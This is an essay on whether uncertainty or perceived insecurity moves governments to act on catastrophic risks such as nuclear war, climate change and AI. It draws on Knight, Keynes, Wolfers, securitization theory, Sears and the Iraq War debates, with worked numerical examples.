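# Uncertainty and Insecurity as Drivers of Political Action on Catastrophic Risk

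## What uncertainty and insecurity mean

A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill, or ruin the lives of, a very large number of people. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid strikes and climate change, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have signed binding treaties on some of these dangers and argued about others for decades. Scholars who try to explain this difference rely on two concepts, uncertainty and insecurity, and often treat them as the same thing.

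Uncertainty means not knowing what will happen or how likely it is, and the unknown outcome may well be good. Perceived insecurity is the sense that something one values, such as a life, a job or a country, could be harmed. The two often occur together, which is why "uncertain times" usually means frightening ones. But a child looking at a wrapped present is uncertain without feeling insecure. It matters for politics which of the two leads governments to act.

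### Knight and Keynes on not knowing

Economists usually start from the distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where someone can work out how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn this year but knows roughly how many in 100,000 will, so it can pool the policies and turn unpredictable losses into a fairly steady annual cost. Knight reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group.

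Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. A person then turns his opinion into so many successes in so many trials and feels toward it as he would toward any other probability. Knight doubted that an intelligent person would often consider a case in such isolation, since most gambles in life can be set against others like them, but he made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake. Nuclear war looks like that exception on the largest scale, so by Knight's reasoning the distinction may have the least effect on behaviour when the stakes are this high.

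Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to distinguish uncertainty from calculable risk. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, because anyone can compute the odds. Life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for a probability in such matters: "We simply do not know." Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as the general condition, which comes in degrees, and calculable risk as a special case.

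Keynes lists the prospect of war and the price of copper in 1957 as equally beyond calculation. In 1937 war frightened many Europeans, but the future price of copper frightened nobody, except perhaps people in the trade. So even the deepest uncertainty on Keynes's scale does not produce a fixed amount of fear. He also did not think that it stops people from acting. The need to decide forces "practical men" to overlook their ignorance and behave as though they had properly calculated every advantage and disadvantage, each multiplied by its probability.

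Knight's vocabulary never fully replaced ordinary usage, in which, as he noted, people talk of the "risk" of a loss and the "uncertainty" of a gain. Writers on catastrophe mostly use "risk" in the ordinary sense, to mean a possible harm, described by how bad it would be and, where it can be estimated, how likely it is. Uncertainty in the broad sense then covers both of Knight's categories, since a roulette player who knows the odds still does not know where the ball will land.

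### Security as a fact and as a feeling

For insecurity the standard distinction comes from the study of international relations. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, defined security in an objective sense as the absence of threats to acquired values, meaning things a nation already has and wants to keep, such as its independence or territory. In a subjective sense it is the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. Each comes in degrees, and they need not match. After the First World War France asked for extra guarantees against Germany on the ground that it was in exceptional danger, and other members of the League of Nations suspected "hysterical apprehension" and wanted an objective assessment. (Wolfers, writing after the second war, credited the French with more foresight than the British about when the German danger would become acute.)

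Wolfers saw that the distinction between actual and perceived insecurity is hard to apply, because nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively. It remains a matter of judgement, and how far a nation's fear differed from the actual danger becomes clear only in hindsight, if at all. Governments therefore have to act on perceived insecurity, either their own or their voters'.

In *Against security*, the political theorist Mark Neocleous traces "security" to the Latin *sine cura*, "without care", and finds that sixteenth-century English writers used it for a careless and even sinful confidence. Hecate in *Macbeth* calls security the chief enemy of mortals. In this older sense, feeling safe is part of what puts people in danger.

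Wolfers also thought that nations react very differently to the same external situation, with some accepting as normal a danger that others find unbearable. He guessed that the most sensitive nations are those that have recently been attacked or have suddenly fallen into danger after a long period of unusual safety. He expected a nation's effort to become more secure to depend partly on whether it has the power to reduce the danger at all. He also thought that nations experience protection as a burden and keep it at the lowest level they consider adequate. Parliaments fought over arms budgets even when nobody disputed that more arms would mean more security.

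### Whether people mind uncertainty for its own sake

The American philosopher John Dewey connected uncertainty and insecurity in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), which asked why philosophers had long ranked pure knowledge above practical work. His answer, in the opening chapter, *Escape from Peril*, was that action is always a gamble and thought seemed to offer a way out of it. He added that "it is not uncertainty per se which men dislike", but the peril of evils that it brings. If people were unsure only about the details of consequences that were sure to be enjoyable, uncertainty would have no sting and would add some adventure to life.

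Knight had come to much the same view eight years earlier. He wrote that people probably do not abhor uncertainty in itself, and that nobody would really prefer a world with everything "cut and dried". He allowed for differences in temperament, noting that some people will hardly take a chance at all while others seem to seek chances out. Both men were generalising without testing the point. Their claims were also about what individuals dislike, which is quite different from what governments do.

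In *The Supremacy of Method*, a later chapter of his book, Dewey argues that uncertain situations "move to evil or to good fortune" and that people in suspense are impatient to do something at once. If they have no means of controlling events, they fall back on acts that resemble ritual. So uncertainty mixed with peril might well lead people to act, but ineffectively.

### Bauman's three kinds of *Unsicherheit*

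German has one word where English has several. *Sicherheit*, as Eisch-Angus (2011), in *You Can't Argue with Security*, points out, covers safety and security and also certainty. The Polish sociologist Zygmunt Bauman used its negative, *Unsicherheit*, to pull apart three troubles that he thought modern societies had run together:

- **Uncertainty:** people no longer know which choices are sensible or which rules will still hold when the results come in.
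- **Insecurity:** what they have gained, such as a job or a place in society, may not stay theirs.
- **Unsafety:** something may hurt their bodies, homes or property.

Bauman's "insecurity" is narrower than perceived insecurity in the general sense, which takes in fear for one's job and fear for one's body alike.

His political claim is that governments answer unsafety because they cannot answer uncertainty or insecurity. In *Floating Insecurity Searching For An Anchor* (2016), which the *Green European Journal* republished in 2017, he argued that states which once promised full employment and comprehensive social security can no longer deliver them. Terrorism suits such governments better, since they can show themselves fighting it every day on thousands of screens. Bauman called this transfer of anxiety "securitisation" and a conjurer's trick. (Scholars of international relations use the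 same word more neutrally, for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.)

The evidence in the essay is mostly about popularity. After President François Hollande declared a state of emergency following the Paris attacks of November 2015, his ratings reached their highest level in three years. In Hungary, approval of Viktor Orbán's border fence rose from 68% in September to 87% a few months later. These figures suggest that voters reward visible action against an enemy they can picture. They do not establish the other half of the claim, that the fear of terrorists was really a worry about work and status. People who have just watched a massacre on the news have good reason to fear terrorists, and Bauman offers no measurement that would separate the two explanations.

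Bauman did not always keep his own categories separate, either. *The perils of 'uncertainty' for fear of crime research*, a chapter on criminology, quotes his 2006 definition of fear as "the name we give to our uncertainty". More broadly, the chapter criticizes writers on modern anxiety for using "uncertainty" to describe conditions about which much is known, such as low pay and domestic violence. That criticism seems right, and it applies to large dangers too. A speaker who calls a well-understood threat "uncertain" may only mean that it is frightening.

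If Bauman is even partly right, though, perceived insecurity can lead a government to act on the wrong problem. A catastrophe with no visible adversary, and no obvious way for ministers to be seen to act, would get less attention than other threats, however large it was.

### One employee in four situations

A single everyday case is enough to fill all four combinations. An employee is thinking about her job.

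| | Does not feel insecure | Feels insecure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Not uncertain** | She has a permanent contract and knows what she will earn next month. | She has a letter ending her job on 31 March. |
| **Uncertain** | She is waiting to hear how large this year's bonus will be. | The firm will dismiss one in ten of its staff and has not said whom. |

The cell with the letter is the most open to dispute. A critic could reply that the employee is still uncertain because she does not know whether she will find other work, and a loss that is certain does nearly always bring uncertain ones with it. But the loss of this job is certain, and it is enough of a threat by itself.

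The bottom row is a counterexample to the idea that fear grows with ignorance. If the firm picks names at random, the employee facing dismissal knows her odds are exactly one in ten, so hers is a "risk" in Knight's sense. The size of a bonus may depend on a manager's mood and have no calculable distribution, yet dismissal is the frightening prospect. The table records only what she feels. If her name is on a dismissal list while she is happily guessing at her bonus, she is secure in Wolfers's subjective sense but not in his objective one.

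### The same expected loss, with and without known odds

A numerical example makes the distinction clearer. Suppose two towns each lie below a dam whose collapse would kill 1,000 people. Dam A has an old design and, based on long records, a 1% chance of collapse each year. Dam B has a new design, and its engineers estimate the chance at between 0 and 2% a year, with every value in that range equally likely, so the mean is also 1%.

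The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the harm. For A it is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. B has the same expected loss because its average probability is also 0.01. The estimates differ in their spread, with a standard deviation of the annual probability of zero for A and about 0.58 percentage points for B.

Over a single year this spread changes nothing, since each town faces a 1% chance of disaster, which is Knight's point about isolated cases. Over a longer period it does matter. The chance that A stands for a whole century is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 37%. For B one has to average the same calculation over every probability from 0 to 2%, and the result is about 43%, because the dam may turn out to be of a very safe kind. There is also more to learn about B. A survey might reveal that its true figure is 0.1% or 1.9%, which gives the town a reason to pay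 for the survey and perhaps a temptation to wait for it. (B is still a mild case. Of some dangers Keynes would have said that nobody is entitled to the 0, the 2 or the mean.)

This arithmetic doesn't measure how threatened the residents feel. The 10 deaths are the same for both towns, and the 0.58 points describe the engineers' knowledge of the dam. A family below A may have lost relatives in an earlier flood, while their neighbour may never have thought about the dam. The people below B may feel safe because nobody has told them about the range. A newspaper photograph of a crack could frighten either town even if the engineers saw no reason to change their estimate. To find out how insecure the residents feel, someone has to ask them or watch what they do.

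### The claim and the questions it raises

The claim examined here is that governments act on catastrophic risks when they or their publics feel insecure, and seldom because the future is uncertain.

Keynes thought that uncertainty does not stop practical people from making decisions, and governments have written into treaties the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Wolfers's example of parliaments haggling over weapons they agreed would make them safer is some reason to doubt that insecurity reliably leads to action. It is also unclear whether evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened can create insecurity. Wolfers guessed that a recent attack makes nations sensitive to danger, but people warning of an unprecedented danger may have little except a calculation to show the public, because there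 are no survivors to describe it and no ruins to photograph.

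## The case that insecurity moves politics

The case for the claim has two parts. Economists and historians of science explain why uncertainty lets a government wait, and psychologists and political scientists explain why waiting becomes politically damaging once people feel threatened.

### Why uncertainty permits delay

Waiting is often the sensible choice. Suppose scientists think there is a 50% chance that a country faces a hazard that would cost it £100 billion. Building complete protection now would cost £30 billion, and never building it would mean an expected loss of £50 billion. But £2 billion of research would settle whether the hazard is real. A government that pays for the research first and builds only if the hazard is real spends £2 billion plus, half the time, another £30 billion. That averages £17 billion, £13 billion less than building now.

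This assumes that the hazard does no harm while the research goes on. If q is the chance that a real hazard strikes before the results arrive, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of pounds, is

2 + 0.5 × [100q + 30(1 − q)] = 17 + 35q

That is less than 30 if q is below about 37%. If the hazard would cost £1,000 billion, the formula becomes 17 + 485q, and waiting is worthwhile only if q is below about 2.7%.

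A catastrophe therefore leaves much less room for delay than an ordinary harm. But q is usually unknown, so a minister who doesn't want to spend £30 billion can assume a low value in good faith. Research also provokes little opposition, whereas regulation imposes costs on particular firms, which hire lobbyists. And a grant programme lets the minister claim to be doing something already.

Firms that stand to lose from regulation can prolong the wait. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how the American tobacco industry did this from 1953, as the evidence linking smoking to cancer grew. The companies could do it without proving that cigarettes were safe, by paying for research and publicising whatever questions remained open. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The book traces the same method, and some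 of the same people, to the dispute over climate change. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds distribute research money, and later, at a think tank called the George C. Marshall Institute, disputed the evidence that human activity was warming the planet.

The tobacco companies knew Washington well, and they spent a great deal of money creating doubt because they believed uncertainty delays regulation. It is harder to say how much this doubt delayed regulation, because tobacco had allies in Congress who would have resisted it anyway.

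Oreskes and Conway also describe a case in which missing proof, which had been a reason to stay calm about smoking and climate, became a reason for alarm. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military strength. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting American submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. The difference seems to be that the panel already regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy. Seitz and his colleagues founded the Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme, and they too seem to have wanted much less certainty about Soviet intentions than about the climate.

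### What a felt threat adds

If a hydrologist tells a town council that floods in its valley could become more frequent, the council has nothing to vote on. If she says that the river will flood the old town this winter unless the council raises the wall by November, she has named a referent object (the thing under threat), a cause, a remedy and a deadline. A councillor who votes against the wall can then expect people to remember that vote in the spring. The hydrologist may know no more than she did before, and may privately put the chance of a flood at one in five.

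The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people separate danger from ignorance in roughly this way. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he summarised studies in which Americans rated as many as 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on characteristics such as how new each was and how much control people had over it. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for ratings that rise and fall together, reduced most of these characteristics to two dimensions:

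- **Dread risk:** people feel dread and a lack of control, expect many deaths, and think that those who bear the risk are not those who benefit.
- **Unknown risk:** people cannot observe the hazard, it is new, science knows little about it, and its harm comes late.

Slovic found that dread mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted to reduce the risk and the more they favoured strict regulation. (Experts judged riskiness mostly by the expected number of deaths a year, so they and the public often talked past each other.)

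This is good evidence that perceived insecurity, more than ignorance, drives the public's demand for regulation. The unknown dimension still has some influence, because uncertainty about a technology makes its threat feel larger. Slovic argued that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology alarms people because they read it as a sign of worse to come. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but led to much stricter regulation of nuclear power, while a train wreck that kills many people may change very little. Slovic's surveys recorded only what people wanted, not whether governments provided it.

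### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory is the most developed account of how a government comes to see a problem as a threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They were less interested in whether a danger is real than in how people come to treat something as a danger. A speaker with some authority, usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object" (the thing to be protected) and asks for exceptional measures, which the normal rules would forbid or slow down. This "securitizing move" succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, lists publics, legislatures and other stakeholders as possible audiences, and adds that they must also tolerate the extraordinary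 response.

The United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how the parts fit together. President George W. Bush was the speaker, the nation was the referent object, and Congress and the public were the audience. Congress passed the Patriot Act just 45 days after the attacks (Cremer and Kemp, *Democratising Risk*, 2021). Among other things, the act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Road accidents killed more than ten times as many people in the United States that year as the attacks did, but nobody proposed suspending ordinary law to prevent them.

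Uncertainty surely contributed to the difference, since road deaths are highly predictable and nobody knew where terrorists would strike next. But that uncertainty mattered because people expected the next attack to kill them.

It is less clear how readily an audience accepts a threat it has never experienced. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. Wolfers guessed almost the reverse, that a recent attack makes a nation sensitive to danger. Both may be partly right, since people who have never experienced a danger have little reason either to deny it or to care about it.

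Feeling threatened is also different from wanting emergency measures. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) summarises Arias's study of how states talk about climate change at the United Nations. Most of that talk did not present the climate as a security issue. The five permanent members of the Security Council framed it that way more readily than other states did, which Arias attributes to what they gain when an issue moves to the council they dominate. Small island states may resist the same move because they would lose control of the agenda. They are among the countries with the most to fear from rising seas, so anyone who looked only for the word "security" in their speeches would underestimate how insecure they feel.

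Securitization theory also explains little about what governments do after the audience has accepted the threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, makes this criticism and uses the habits of each system's administrators to explain why similar warnings lead to different rules. Insecurity may put a danger on the agenda without determining the policy.

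### Which threats politicians choose

In *The Political Construction of Collective Insecurity*, the sociologist Béland (2005) argued that politicians raise some alarms and play down others mostly because of blame. He defined insecurity as fear or anxiety that stems from "a concrete or alleged lack of protection", and he asked when private worries become public issues. Politicians claim credit for good news and try to escape blame for bad news. Béland thought that blame matters more where people feel insecure, because voters hold officeholders responsible even for things they did not cause, such as a private company's layoffs. So once the public feels threatened, doing nothing puts a minister's own career at risk.

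The same motive can make a minister hide a threat. Béland's example is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in Britain. Conservative ministers played down the danger to human health for almost a decade, until a public panic in 1996 forced them to acknowledge it. They then tried to shift the blame to foreign governments for banning British beef. As long as few people were paying attention, denial was the easier way to avoid blame. The example fits the claim well but not perfectly, because the government had banned the cattle offal most likely to carry the disease from human food in 1989, seven years before the panic, when the danger to people was still speculative.

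Béland thought that politicians were limited in what they could turn into a threat. Each policy area has what he called a "threat infrastructure", the features of the danger that make it easier or harder for politicians to use. Terrorism comes in sudden, violent episodes and has obvious culprits, so it produces waves of panic and sweeping laws. Unemployment and global warming build up slowly, and nobody can blame them on a single group. He expected officials to find unsafe cars more pressing than global warming, even though warming is by far the larger problem. Bauman put the same idea more cynically, complaining that terrorism suits governments better than job insecurity does.

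Political institutions matter too. In the United States, power is divided and party leaders cannot order members of Congress to vote for a bill. Béland argued that bold laws therefore rarely pass without a short-term crisis, which gives their supporters a strong reason to create a sense of crisis. He expected a weaker version of this pattern in other countries. Researchers could test whether, as his argument implies, a British or Canadian government with a disciplined majority needs less public alarm before it acts on a danger.

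Béland offered this as a framework for later research and did not claim to have tested it. The one statistical result he cites is Robb Willer's finding that terror warnings after September 2001 consistently raised President Bush's popularity. This finding shows that a leader can gain from fear, but not that fear changed any policy.

### Fear of a rival and fear for everyone

Nuclear weapons have not produced more action to remove the danger than anything else has, though they should have if fear makes governments act. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why. He defended his dissertation on the question at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023) and died the following March. He built on the idea of "macrosecuritization", in which the thing to be protected is larger than a single state and may be the whole of humanity.

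Sears argued in the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, that no world authority can speak for humanity's security, so the great powers decide the matter among themselves. Agreement is possible when their leaders see a new danger as a threat to everyone, but when they see it as a matter of national security, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Which view leaders take depends, he thought, on how stable the balance of power is, the goals and strength of the domestic groups that raise alarms, and what leaders believe about the threat. He applied this to the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014.

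The atomic case had nearly every element that securitization theory requires. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch represented the only state that had the bomb, said that humanity was in danger, and proposed international control as the remedy. The audience that mattered did not accept his case. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, examines what followed. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's online summary, says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the threat and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, states had arranged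 their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up.

Insecurity did move governments in those years. The Soviet Union wanted a bomb because the United States had one, and each side then built more because it feared the other. But, as Sears argues, a government that feels insecure about a rival can respond in ways that increase the danger to everyone else.

Lewis-Jones agrees with Sears that human survival should come first, but he thinks states will pursue it only if they can present it as in their national interest. They could do so, since a general nuclear war would destroy the states that fought it, but nuclear states have relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate, to protect the nation. Lewis-Jones suggests that they have also become attached to their identity as nuclear powers. If he is right, a better argument about national interest might not be enough to persuade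 them.

A third explanation concerns time. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that every attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has failed so far. They studied the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992, and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent conditions, which people can live with and which have no deadline.

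### How to avoid arguing in a circle

The claim that insecurity moves politics is true by definition, and no event could count against it, if the political outcome is the only evidence of how insecure people felt. A historian might explain the Patriot Act by saying that Americans felt insecure, then cite the Act as evidence that they did. Someone else might say that governments have done little about the climate because people do not feel threatened enough, then cite how little governments have done as evidence of that.

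Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde partly anticipated this problem. They call an issue securitized once the argument has gained enough acceptance to make emergency measures possible, even if the government never adopts them. But acceptance is hard to observe, and the easiest sign of it to find is the adoption of those measures. Scholars have made the problem worse by mostly studying successes, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov criticise this neglect of failures. If every case in a study contains both alarm and action, the study cannot show that alarm made any difference.

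To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure insecurity before the government responds, using evidence that doesn't depend on the response. Early opinion polls are the obvious source. They should ask separately how likely people think a danger is, how much it worries them and how it ranks against other problems, because the answers can differ a great deal. Private papers, such as diaries and cabinet minutes, show what leaders feared when they had no public to impress, although archives may keep them closed for decades and ministers also try to impress each other. Official threat assessments are dated, so researchers can check that they came before the response. But the people who write them may know what the reader wants to hear, and Team B showed that an assessment can reflect existing fear more than evidence.

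Speeches are a fourth source of evidence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* codes texts by whether they describe the climate in terms of security, conflict, instability or the business of the Security Council. Coders can apply these rules without knowing which policy followed. The rules treat talk of existential harm or rising seas as a borderline case when the text doesn't claim that it is a matter for security institutions. The measure therefore records how people talk about the climate and may miss the fear itself.

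Even a good poll taken before a political decision can mislead about whether public fear caused it. Béland says that President Bush dramatised the threat from Saddam Hussein to justify invading Iraq in 2003. A poll taken just before the invasion would have shown a frightened public, as if fear had caused the war. But if Bush had already decided to invade, his decision caused the fear. Only the private papers could show which came first.

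A single event may also cause both fear and a new law without the fear causing the law. A disaster might frighten the public, for instance, and also teach officials that a safety rule was useless. The best tests would compare dangers that experts understand about equally well but that frighten people to different degrees. If governments respond to the more frightening dangers and neglect the others, that supports the claim that insecurity moves politics. Firm action on a well-documented danger that worried neither the public nor leaders would count against it, as would widespread fear that led to no action.

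Many people fear nuclear war, but their fear does not seem to lead to political action. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* reports that many Americans and Russians, both during the Cold War and more recently, have thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them. Yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues gave two main reasons. People thought they could do nothing about nuclear war, and they saw it as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment was a problem now. Rendall (2022) likewise argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that the lack of easy solutions encourages governments and publics to put more pressing concerns first.

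A defender of the claim can reply that these people had the fear but lacked a remedy and a deadline, and that political action requires all three. That reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. It also makes the claim circular again if anyone decides after the fact whether a remedy existed. A remedy was, after all, proposed in 1946, and others were proposed in every later round of disarmament talks. To test the narrower claim, a researcher would have to establish in advance, from polls or records, whether people believed that something could work and that it had to happen soon.

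### Whether insecurity ought to move politics

Several scholars accept much of the case that insecurity moves politics but reject a conclusion that people worried about a catastrophe might draw from it, that they should frighten the public. Psychologists have tested frightening messages directly, with mixed results.

Wæver generally prefers "desecuritization", taking an issue out of emergency politics and returning it to ordinary debate. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva links securitization theory with this agenda and describes the theory as treating security as bad or as a failure of the political process. In the 1990s many scholars wanted to extend the word "security" to poverty, the environment and gender equality. Wæver objected that they had not considered how the word's logic of "us and them" would affect those subjects. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*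 reaches a similar view about AI and recommends managing risks through conventional policymaking.

The objection is especially strong when the referent object is humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears by asking who would get to speak for humanity. They answer that it would probably be the most powerful states, which could then present their own interests as everyone's. They add that people have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, and that earlier ideas of who counted as human excluded many people.

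Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat from a risk more sharply than most writers on catastrophe do. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk concerns the conditions that might make some later harm possible, and those conditions are nearly everywhere. A government can end an emergency justified by a threat when the threat ends, but it would never have an obvious time to end one declared against the mere possibility of harm.

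Cremer and Kemp worry about the harm that a response to danger can do. They call governments' tendency to respond with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They argue that fear makes such powers easier to justify, and that fear of human extinction could justify almost any measure. Their main historical example is the American reaction to nuclear weapons, which gave the president alone the ability to launch an attack and made the military and intelligence agencies more secretive. They think these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

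They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. The finding is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government with weak public services may both lose more people in a disaster and rely more on emergency powers.

The most extreme case in Cremer and Kemp's paper is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2019 how civilisation could survive if a future invention let small groups destroy it. One possibility he described was that everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officers could spot and stop preparations for an attack. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence such surveillance would work, and that the people running it might well be the ones building the dangerous technology.

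Sears made the opposite case in *Existential Security* (2020). He argued that security means protecting something from threats to its survival, and that human-made dangers that could end civilisation fit that meaning better than most things governments already call security. He agreed with the critics about national security, which he thought could even worsen such dangers. He also thought that "human security", an older framework focused on the safety of individuals, could not deal with them. He therefore proposed a separate framework in which humankind is the thing to be protected.

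A supporter of Sears could add that ordinary politics, which Wæver prefers, is not always available. Nuclear weapons have been a security matter, with budgets, commanders and secrecy, since before the public knew they existed. If nobody argues for the security of humanity, the security of the nation remains the only kind under discussion. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, doubts that survival is a neutral goal even then, because nuclear states now base their own survival on a threat to annihilate everyone.

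*The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025), a conference paper that draws on Sears's work and shares his aim, acknowledges that establishing existential security would be costly and would carry a securitization risk of its own.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Cremer and Kemp object to leaders who use public concern to escape normal rules, not to the concern itself. They say that citizens are often more averse to catastrophic risk than their governments, and that concern and readiness to act often rise when people deliberate about a danger together. Their example of restraint is the 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research, and governments negotiated it without giving anyone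 emergency powers.

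## Two rival explanations: acting on uncertainty, and failing to believe

Two explanations compete with the claim that insecurity moves governments to act. Some officials and scholars think uncertainty alone can make a government act, because nobody can rule out the worst. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks uncertainty explains very little. In his view, people already know enough about the catastrophes ahead but do not believe what they know.

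### Rumsfeld and the war in Iraq

Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, gave the best-known version of the argument from uncertainty. At NATO headquarters in June 2002, a reporter asked him why he thought the danger from terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the known facts showed. He replied that he had reviewed old intelligence on several countries and compared when things had happened with when anyone found out (Rumsfeld 2002, *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6*). Governments that spent heavily on intelligence had missed important events for two years, six years and in some cases thirteen. He concluded that besides the gaps officials know about there are "unknown unknowns", and complained that threat assessments almost always leave these out.

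He added that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Whether it is depends on how good the search was. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that a country has a hidden weapon, and that a search would find an existing weapon with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A search that had a 20% chance of success but found nothing lowers a starting probability of 50% only to 44%. If the search had a 90% chance of success, the probability falls to 9%. Rumsfeld's stories of late discoveries are a good reason to think that d, the search's chance of success, is small, but they don't justify starting from 50% rather than 2%. The starting figure has to come from somewhere else, such as what the country has done before or how much the official fears it.

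The journalist Ron Suskind reported a more extreme version in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

Taken literally, the doctrine gives a 1% chance a hundred times its normal weight. If a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it means an expected loss of 1,000 lives. A war that removed the danger but killed 20,000 people would look worthwhile to someone who treated the attack as certain, even though it would kill twenty times as many people as it could be expected to save. Many other catastrophes also have a 1% chance of happening. A government can't treat them all as certain, and the doctrine provides no way to choose among them.

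The Bush administration argued along similar lines in its *National Security Strategy* of September 2002. Lawyers had often held that a state may strike first only if an attack is imminent, which usually meant that it could see armies mobilising. The administration replied that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such warning, and that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for striking early, even without knowing when or where the attack would come. It admitted uncertainty only about the time and place of an attack, and took the enemy and his intentions as known. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* observes that the doctrine threatened rogue states whether or not anyone could show they had links to terrorist groups of global reach.

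A defender of the insecurity claim can reply that officials already felt insecure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that uncertainty only removed the need for proof. The best evidence for this reply comes from Rumsfeld, who told a Senate committee in July 2003 that the coalition had not invaded Iraq because of any dramatic new evidence of banned weapons. He said the coalition saw the existing evidence "in a new light" because the attacks had "changed our appreciation of our vulnerability" (Rumsfeld, 2003, *Testimony on Iraq*). If that is right, the government's behaviour changed because officials felt in greater danger, while the evidence about Iraq stayed much the same.

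Rumsfeld had a motive for saying so. PBS NewsHour's *Rumsfeld Defends Pre- and Post-Iraq War Actions* (2003) notes that he testified just after the White House had announced that a claim about Iraq seeking uranium in Niger rested on forged documents. An official whose evidence is being discredited may well prefer to say that it was never the reason for acting. But a speech on the White House website (2003), from the month before the invasion, made the same connection. The speaker said that Americans had seen the attacks as a sign of far deadlier ones to come, which might kill 30,000 people instead of 3,000. Both statements are public arguments for the war, so they are weaker evidence than private papers would be.

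The attacks also made officials more uncertain, which is another difficulty for the reply. Officials who had never imagined airliners being used as missiles had reason to wonder what else they had failed to imagine. The Iraq case alone cannot separate the effects of this new doubt from those of the new fear.

A comparison helps a little. In February 2004 newspapers reported on a study of abrupt climate change that the Pentagon had commissioned. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, quote its warning that a disaster "could start tomorrow and we would not know for another five years". This was Rumsfeld's own kind of argument, and it came from a report for his own department, yet the United States stayed outside the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time. Climate change had the deep uncertainty and the enormous possible harm, but no enemy and no recent attack.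 (It also had a powerful industry on the other side, so the comparison is far from clean.)

### Governing dangers that nobody can calculate

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck applied the argument from uncertainty much more widely. In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, he argued that modern industry produces dangers that insurers cannot calculate as they did older ones. Nobody can foresee the particular accident, and people live permanently with the possibility of one.

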